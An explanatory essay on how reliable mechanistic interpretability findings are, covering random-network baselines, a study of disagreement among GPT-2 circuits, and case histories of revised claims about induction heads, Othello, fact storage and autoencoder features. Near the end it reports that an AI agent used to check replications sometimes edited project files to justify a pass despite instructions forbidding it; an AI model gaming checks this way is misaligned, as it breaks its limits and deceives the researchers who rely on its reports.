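In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar check, in which interpretability researchers run their whole analysis on a network known to lack the mechanism.

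The simplest baseline is a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that sparse autoencoders can find apparently interpretable features even in randomly initialised transformers. A good interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

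To turn the comparison into a statistical test, researchers apply the same method to *B* random networks and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1).

If the trained network beats every one of 100 random networks, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. Beating every one of 20 is enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes (classifiers that read activations) on trained and randomised models. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised copies. In a test of whether Pythia-160M represents the locations of places, the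 last layers of the trained model clearly beat copies with randomised layers, though much of the information was already in the embeddings, which the copies kept.

These results show that a probe can find much of the information about sentiment without using anything BERT learned, because the words themselves are informative. This doesn't mean that BERT's layers lack that information. Researchers can ask narrower questions by randomising only one block of the network, or by using a copy saved partway through training.

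Researchers can also test the circuit rather than the network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduced statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it is minimal. Of the six published circuits tested, those built into a model by hand met these criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. A natural baseline for a discovered circuit is a random one of the same size, since a large enough circuit may do well whatever it contains.

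If a method passes a null test, it doesn't simply find an explanation wherever it is applied. Two careful researchers might still find different explanations for the same trained network.

### Thousands of reasonable analyses of one task

Mahale tested this on GPT-2 small and the Mary and John task in *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 12, 2026). He asked whether circuits could support the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, and whether two competent analysts who used the same tool with different but defensible settings would file the same statement.

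Mahale varied seven choices, including the rule for ranking connections, the ablation method, the way of corrupting prompts and the measure of success. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale published the analysis plan before running the main experiment, which makes it hard to adjust the settings afterwards to get a striking result. The plan covered 18,480 combinations, but one of the ranking rules crashed in the software library, leaving 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the required threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit that did.

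A fixed program then converted each circuit into a short claim, stating whether the behaviour is mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. Nine different claims came up. For two combinations drawn at random, the chance that their claims differ is

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)],

where *N* is the number of combinations, *n* is the number that gave a particular claim, and the sum runs over all nine claims. The result was 73.2%. With nine claims, the highest possible value is about 89%.

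The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the combinations, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. Even the most lenient standard Mahale had set required at least 80% of the combinations to support a claim before it was fit to file. In the median pair of circuits, only 4% of the connections found in either circuit were in both.

Some of this disagreement comes from differences in size, so Mahale repeated the calculation with various choices held fixed.

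| What Mahale held fixed | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| The ablation method | 70.1% |
| The measure of success | 59.4% |
| Nothing, but the claim leaves out size | 57.3% |
| The size of the circuit | 27.5% |
| The size of the circuit, and the claim leaves out size | 27.1% |

No single setting accounts for most of the disagreement, so a regulator could not solve the problem by standardising just one. Size matters far more, but the analyst does not choose it directly because it results from the analysis.

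When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, discovered circuits gave more consistent claims than random ones (27.5% of discovered pairs differed, compared with 42.3% of random pairs). Over all sizes together, random circuits gave more consistent claims (67.7% of pairs differed), because any random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches nearly every part of GPT-2, so these large circuits all lead to the same claim.

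| Connections in the circuit | Combinations | Discovered pairs with different claims | Random pairs with different claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

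The discovered circuits are more consistent up to 200 connections and less consistent from 500 to 2,000. The table also shows that the 27.5% figure averages the largest circuits, which always lead to the same claim, with those of 2,000 connections or fewer, where between a third and nearly three-fifths of pairs lead to different claims.

The circuits might be different samples of one mechanism, since Bayat Makou and colleagues (2026) found structurally different circuits that carry out the same computation. To test this, Mahale checked whether the circuits get the same prompts right. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of prompts, but circuits with their accuracy would agree almost that often by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.015.

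This answer is weaker than it looks because many of the circuits barely perform the task. A third of the circuits have only ten connections and choose the right name about 51% of the time, which is close to chance. Circuits this close to chance will agree only by chance, whatever they were sampled from. A researcher who required a faithful circuit before stopping would have rejected these. Just over half the surviving combinations used one measure, comprehensiveness, which rejected only 13 of 3,960 candidates. The 73.2% is therefore a fair estimate of how much the claims vary under Mahale's rules, but not of how often two published, well-tested circuits would conflict.

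Mahale stresses that the study covers one model and one task, and that nobody knows whether the result holds for larger models. A replication on Pythia-160M was planned but had not been run when the paper appeared. Mahale also notes that the rejection rate is high and uneven, and that the settings come from one software library and leave out at least one defensible ablation method. Mahale calls the disagreement rate a lower bound for that reason, but this doesn't follow, since an extra method could agree with the existing ones and lower the rate.

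### When several explanations can be right

Philosophers of science have long argued that one phenomenon can have several correct explanations. For example, physicists can describe the same motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. On this pluralist view, finding many explanations of a network is not a problem, and researchers should choose the one that best serves their purpose.

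This removes some of the apparent conflicts. The clock and the pizza, for example, both fit the more general description based on approximate cosets. In the two-unit network, the claim that unit A is enough to produce the output doesn't contradict the same claim about unit B. Circuits found with zero ablation and with mean ablation can also both be correct.

Even "early layers" and "late layers" may conflict less than Mahale suggests. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, early heads detect the repeated name and late heads copy the other name, so both claims could describe part of the same process. They contradict each other only if each means that most of the computation happens in those layers, which is how they are worded in Mahale's program.

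Pluralism can't reconcile explanations that answer the same question at the same level but predict different results. "A is the mechanism" implies that removing A will stop the behaviour, and in the two-unit network it won't. An engineer who relied on that claim to remove a dangerous ability would fail. Méloux and colleagues fixed the behaviour, the level of detail and the tests so that differences of purpose couldn't account for their results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that researchers are free to choose what they want explained, but once they have chosen, how well an explanation answers their question is a fact about the network.

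The same paper argues that identifiability should matter even more to realists, who believe each network has one true algorithm, because they need evidence that can single it out. Pluralists can accept several explanations, but they still have to check whether the explanations agree on the interventions that matter for their purpose. If the explanations agree, researchers can choose whichever is most convenient. Otherwise, they can run the intervention on which the explanations differ, or report every explanation that remains.

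## How published claims have fared

A wrong explanation can pass any one of these checks, so knowing how often published claims have later needed revision would help in judging a new one. Nobody appears to have counted. A proper count would require selecting claims without regard to their fame and retesting all of them.

The closest attempt is *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026). They built an AI agent that reruns an interpretability project's code, tries to reproduce the results, and tests whether the findings extend to new models or inputs. Over 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility check. But AI agents had produced 20 of the projects, and the other ten were code repositories written by people. The evaluating agent also ran three times on each project, and a project failed a check if any run failed it. Many failures came from missing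 packages or code that crashed, which are weak evidence about whether a claim is true.

Some failures were more serious. The repository for one published method of removing concepts from a model lacked the code for two of the paper's experiments. An AI-generated project that tried to replicate the indirect object circuit concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance. Human reviewers using the same checklists took 2.2 hours per project on average, and the agent took about an hour or less. It should therefore be feasible to count how many published claims pass these checks, at least for papers that share their code.

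*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* also mentions Second Look Research, which produces open replications of interpretability and AI safety studies and ran a replication fellowship in the summer of 2026. The group has worked on a small number of influential papers, so its results can't give a replication rate for the whole field either.

Famous cases can't show how often claims need revision, because researchers are more likely to recheck well-known claims and more likely to publish some results than others. Suppose 30 of 100 claims need revision. Researchers recheck 20 and find that six need it. They publish all six corrections but only two of the 14 confirmations, since journals and conferences prefer surprising results. Six of the eight published rechecks, or 75%, then report a needed revision, when the true rate is 30%. Bias can also make the rate look too low, because a student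 who fails to replicate a famous result may assume the mistake is their own and drop the project.

Individual cases can still show what kinds of revision happen and what evidence came before them. Five outcomes cover the cases below.

- Contradicted: later evidence shows that the claim is false of the networks it was about.
- Narrowed: a weaker or more limited version of the claim survives.
- Reinterpreted: the observations hold up, but later researchers give a different account of what the network is doing.
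- Absorbed: a fuller account includes the claim and explains why it was true.
- Standing: later tests support the claim or give no reason to change it.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

An induction head continues text that has appeared before. In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models.

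"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. If the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the difference is 0.4. The paper tracked this difference in 34 transformers during training. It jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window.

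One-layer models can't form induction heads, because these need a head in an earlier layer to label each token with the one before it. One-layer models also never showed the sudden improvement in in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to give a single layer access to the previous token, one-layer models showed the improvement too. Ablating induction heads in small models without MLPs removed almost all of their in-context learning.

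"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations for its largest models. Its table rates the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as medium and correlational, and its abstract calls the evidence "preliminary and indirect". The paper also suggests a rival explanation, that at the stage of training when induction heads form, models may be learning to combine layers in general, which makes induction heads possible along with other mechanisms.

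Many researchers instead use "in-context learning" to mean picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. For example, a model given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" should answer "Cairo". Olsson and colleagues discussed this meaning but chose theirs because it is more general. They added that the two correlate on average.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested both meanings in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the task, such as "give the capital". To find the function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured how much this restored the right answer.

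Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly different heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both. But function vector heads also tend to score highly as induction heads, typically around the 90th to 95th percentile. A researcher who ablates many induction heads will therefore also remove some function vector heads, and may attribute their effect to induction. Yin and Steinhardt corrected for this by sparing the top 2% of function vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa.

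With that correction, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters lowered accuracy on few-example tasks about as much as ablating random heads did, while ablating function vector heads still lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, ablating either kind of head had a similar effect on accuracy. Ablating induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than ablating function vector heads did in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the choice of measure accounts for most of the disagreement with earlier work.

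They also found that many function vector heads began training as induction heads, and suggested that models may need the simpler mechanism first. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by making copying less useful during training. They trained a billion-parameter model and left out of the loss every token it could have predicted by copying an earlier pair of tokens, which removed 31.7% of the training signal. After 5,000 steps, the model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, scored 93.5%.

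On 34 tasks whose answers the model has to produce rather than copy, the altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the examples in the prompt never included the right answer, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. So a model doesn't need the sudden arrival of strong induction heads to learn such tasks. This conclusion is tentative because both scores are low, the main comparison uses one training run of each kind, and the altered model still had some weak induction heads.

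A more modest claim about induction heads has held up well. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating every induction head reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on synthetic token sequences. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters also did much worse without its induction heads, but stayed above chance.

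The 2025 correction may itself need narrowing. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary model of 3 billion parameters with two less common designs. One began training with few layers and grew by copying them, and the other passes its activations through the same layers more than once. Ablating the highest-ranked induction heads hurt both designs more than it hurt the ordinary model, on few-example tasks as well as on later tokens. Function vector heads remained important, but how much a model relies on induction seems to depend partly on its design.

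### The board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a disc changes colour when the opponent traps it between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. After training on about 20 million randomly generated games, about one in 10,000 of the model's predictions was an illegal move.

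Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums, were wrong about 20% of the time, while a probe with an extra layer was wrong only 1.7%. They concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

They then tested whether the network uses this information. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed, and compared the network's moves with the legal moves on the new board. The network made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The adjustment also worked on boards that no legal game could reach, which the network couldn't have memorised.

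About five months later, Neel Nanda showed that the representation is linear after all. He developed the result with Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network predicts moves for both players, so it represents each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent). Because "mine" means black on black's turn and white on white's, its direction matches black about as often as white over a whole game, and a linear probe for black works poorly. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right more than 99% of the time in the later layers. Moving the activations along these directions also changed the predicted moves as intended.

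Li and colleagues were therefore right that the representation exists and affects the moves, but wrong about its form. Their linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict each piece's colour rather than whether it was "mine". The original interventions could not have exposed this mistake, because a nonlinear probe can compute colour from "mine" and whose turn it is.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) examined how the network computes the state of the board. Much of the computation seems to consist of many separate rules, each covering a few squares. One rule might apply only when a player has just moved to a particular square and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. This is consistent with the evidence that the network tracks the board, but it counts against the idea that the network has a compact program that applies the rules of Othello in the same way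 everywhere, which the term "world model" can suggest. A network that relies on local rules could also fail on unusual positions that none of them covers.

### Where a model keeps a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked where the 48-layer GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as "the Space Needle is in Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs. The first is an ordinary run on the prompt. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", so that the model usually no longer gives the right answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one activation from the first run, and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns.

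Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring the output of a run of neighbouring MLP layers at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs store facts about a subject and retrieve them when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. They tested this by changing the weights of one such MLP to rewrite single facts, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and the edits worked well.

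Eleven months later, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing helps to choose which layer to edit. If a fact is stored where tracing locates it, an edit should work best there. They traced each fact in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited it at several layers. The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was close to zero. The choice of layer strongly affected success, but after accounting for it, tracing results explained almost none of the remaining variation. Even in variants of the editing problem that resembled tracing more closely, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation in success.

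This result makes the successful edits weak evidence about where the model stores facts, because a layer can override a fact without storing it. Makelov and colleagues later described one way this could happen, in which a patch works through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

The activations at the subject's last token clearly can carry the fact, and Hase and colleagues did not show that they are unimportant. The exact pattern of the tracing results depends on the method, however. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2024), Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda found that the middle-layer MLPs stood out less when they replaced the subject with another real one instead of adding noise. The surviving claim is that information about the subject passes through these layers on its way to the answer.

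### Autoencoder features as basic units

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 features, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. In a blind comparison, human raters found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Replacing the MLP's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP provides.

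Bricken and colleagues claimed that features were a better unit of analysis than neurons. It soon became common to think that features are the basic units of a model's activity and that a good enough autoencoder would find them. Three later findings are evidence against this stronger claim.

In *A is for Absorption* (2024), David Chanin and colleagues found that a feature can look like a detector for a concept and still miss obvious cases. Their example is a feature for words that start with S, which fires on most such words but not on "short". This happens because autoencoders learn to use as few active features as possible. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of one direction for "starts with S" and another for the word's meaning. A dictionary with a separate feature for each direction needs two active features to rebuild it. If the "short" feature absorbs the S direction, the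 dictionary can rebuild the activation equally well with that feature alone, and the S feature stays silent. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* therefore recommends checking how many cases of a concept a feature catches, and using interventions to rule out absorption as the reason for any it misses.

The second finding comes from Leask and colleagues (2025), whose work Lin and Liu describe as the only earlier study to test an unstated assumption of this kind directly. Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and moved features from the larger autoencoder into the smaller one. About a third of the larger autoencoder's features were missing from the smaller one. This alone does little damage to the idea that features are basic units, since a smaller autoencoder has room for fewer of them. Stronger evidence against the idea is that many of the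 larger autoencoder's features turned out to be combinations of simpler ones, so a larger autoencoder doesn't simply add missing units to a correct list.

Lin and Liu argue that if no standard set of features exists, the choice of dictionary is arbitrary and researchers can't justify crediting a behaviour to a single feature. This seems too strong, because two dictionaries may describe the same activity at different levels of detail, and intervening on a feature has the same effect whether or not the dictionary is standard.

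The third finding is the most direct evidence of instability, because it involves no change in dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting points. Each had about 131,000 features, and only 30% of the features were shared. A researcher who names a feature and builds a circuit on it might not find that feature again after retraining the autoencoder. The autoencoder's design may be partly responsible, since Song and colleagues (2025) report a consistency score of 0.80, where 1 is perfect, for a kind that fixes the number of active features.

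### The claims side by side

The table adds four cases from earlier sections and separates claims from the same paper where they had different fates.

| Claim and year | Evidence on which researchers declared success | Later finding and year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads continue repeated sequences (2021) | Weights and attention patterns in small models | Some larger models can only guess on synthetic sequences without them (2025) | Standing |
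| Induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models (2022) | Timing in 34 models, ablations in small ones | Few-example tasks depend mainly on function vector heads (2025) | Narrowed |
| An Othello network represents the board and uses it (2022) | Probes, and edits that changed its moves | Simpler edits also change its moves (2023) | Standing |
| The board representation is nonlinear (2022) | Linear probes for black and white did badly | Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" do well (2023) | Contradicted |
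| The Othello network has a model of the game (2022) | The same probes and edits | Many local rules work out the board (2024) | Reinterpreted |
| Middle-layer MLPs store facts (2022) | Causal tracing and successful edits | Tracing doesn't predict where edits work (2023) | Narrowed |
| Autoencoder features are basic units (2023) | Human ratings and loss recovered | Features absorb one another, break into parts and vary between runs (2024–2025) | Narrowed |
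| A 26-head circuit identifies the indirect object (2022) | The circuit kept 87% of the model's performance | The same heads handle harder prompts, but the stated algorithm doesn't (2024) | Narrowed |
| A network does modular addition by adding angles (2023) | Some of the weights, fitted formulas, ablations | A general procedure covers this algorithm and a rival (2025) | Absorbed |
| Networks combine shuffles by multiplying matrices (2023) | Some of the weights, fitted formulas, ablations | The matrices set the heights of points, which the neurons compare (2024) | Reinterpreted |
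| Networks combine shuffles by using cosets (2024) | Patterns in the weights, interventions | The cosets follow from the same comparison of heights (2024) | Absorbed |
| Line detectors feed curve detectors in an image model (2021) | Weights and a hand-built copy | Autoencoders find further curve detectors (2024) | Standing |

The totals mean little, since the Othello paper could be counted as one claim instead of three. The link between evidence and outcome is more informative. The four narrowed claims rested mainly on interventions, behavioural scores or loss recovered. In each case the measured effect was real, but the claim also covered something the researchers hadn't measured, such as a different kind of in-context learning or a harder set of prompts.

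Where researchers had read some of the weights, as in modular addition and group multiplication, the patterns they reported held up, but later work changed the account of the steps whose weights they hadn't read. The one contradicted claim rested on a failure to find something, which is evidence only against the things the researchers looked for. Curve detectors are the only case with a hand-built copy, and fewer people have tried to overturn that account, so it provides almost no evidence about hand-built copies in general.

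Researchers took between five months and nearly three years to revise these claims. The Othello correction was quick because the network was small, anyone could download it, and the new test needed only a different set of labels. The induction claim took longest because function vector heads, the rival mechanism, did not appear in the literature until 2023, and testing the claim required ablations on much larger models than the ones Olsson and colleagues had ablated. A claim may therefore stand for a year only because nobody has thought of the alternative.

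In most of these cases, the researchers had identified the weakness themselves. Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence and distinguished the two meanings of in-context learning. Wang and colleagues published the completeness test that their circuit failed. Bricken and colleagues reported that features split into finer ones as the dictionary grows, which anticipates part of what Leask and colleagues found. So Lin and Liu's complaint that the autoencoder papers could not have anticipated the later corrections is a little unfair, although nobody had listed "these are the basic units" as an assumption to test. There are two exceptions. The researchers who claimed that the board was represented nonlinearly did not question their choice of labels, and Meng and colleagues offered their successful edits as support for the account of fact storage they drew from causal tracing.

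A paper's limitations section is a good guide to where its claims will later be revised, partly because other researchers use it to decide where to look. They may never find the gaps that nobody mentioned.

### Reviewing claims after publication

The corrections above are scattered across papers and blog posts, and a reader of the original paper may never see them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Michael Lan and colleagues, proposes a public platform where researchers could keep reviewing a study after publication. It would collect failed replications, partial results and comments too small for their own paper. One such result appears in a comment on LessWrong, a discussion forum. Somebody retested the indirect object circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference.

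The platform would also record what each claim depends on. If an assumption failed, the platform would mark every claim that relied on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims. This could have helped with induction heads. If researchers had recorded that a conclusion about few-example tasks depended on the token-loss difference, the platform would have flagged that conclusion as soon as the 2025 result appeared. Over time, reviewers would turn the practices that proved useful into shared guidelines, which anyone could challenge with evidence.

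Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform doesn't yet have the active users it needs. Researchers currently get little credit for checking other people's work, so the proposal includes public portfolios of reviews and credit for partial contributions. They also suggest that AI agents could trace claims back to their sources and rerun experiments. But in Bai and colleagues' early trials of this approach, the agent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade it.

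Lan and colleagues also warn of "a false sense of rigor when a study passes a checklist". They want reviewers to treat the guidelines as a minimum to weigh along with other evidence, not as a guarantee that a study is correct. In interpretability, for example, the coset account of group multiplication would probably have satisfied any checklist written at the time, and its gap was discovered only when Wu and colleagues tried to turn it into a proof.
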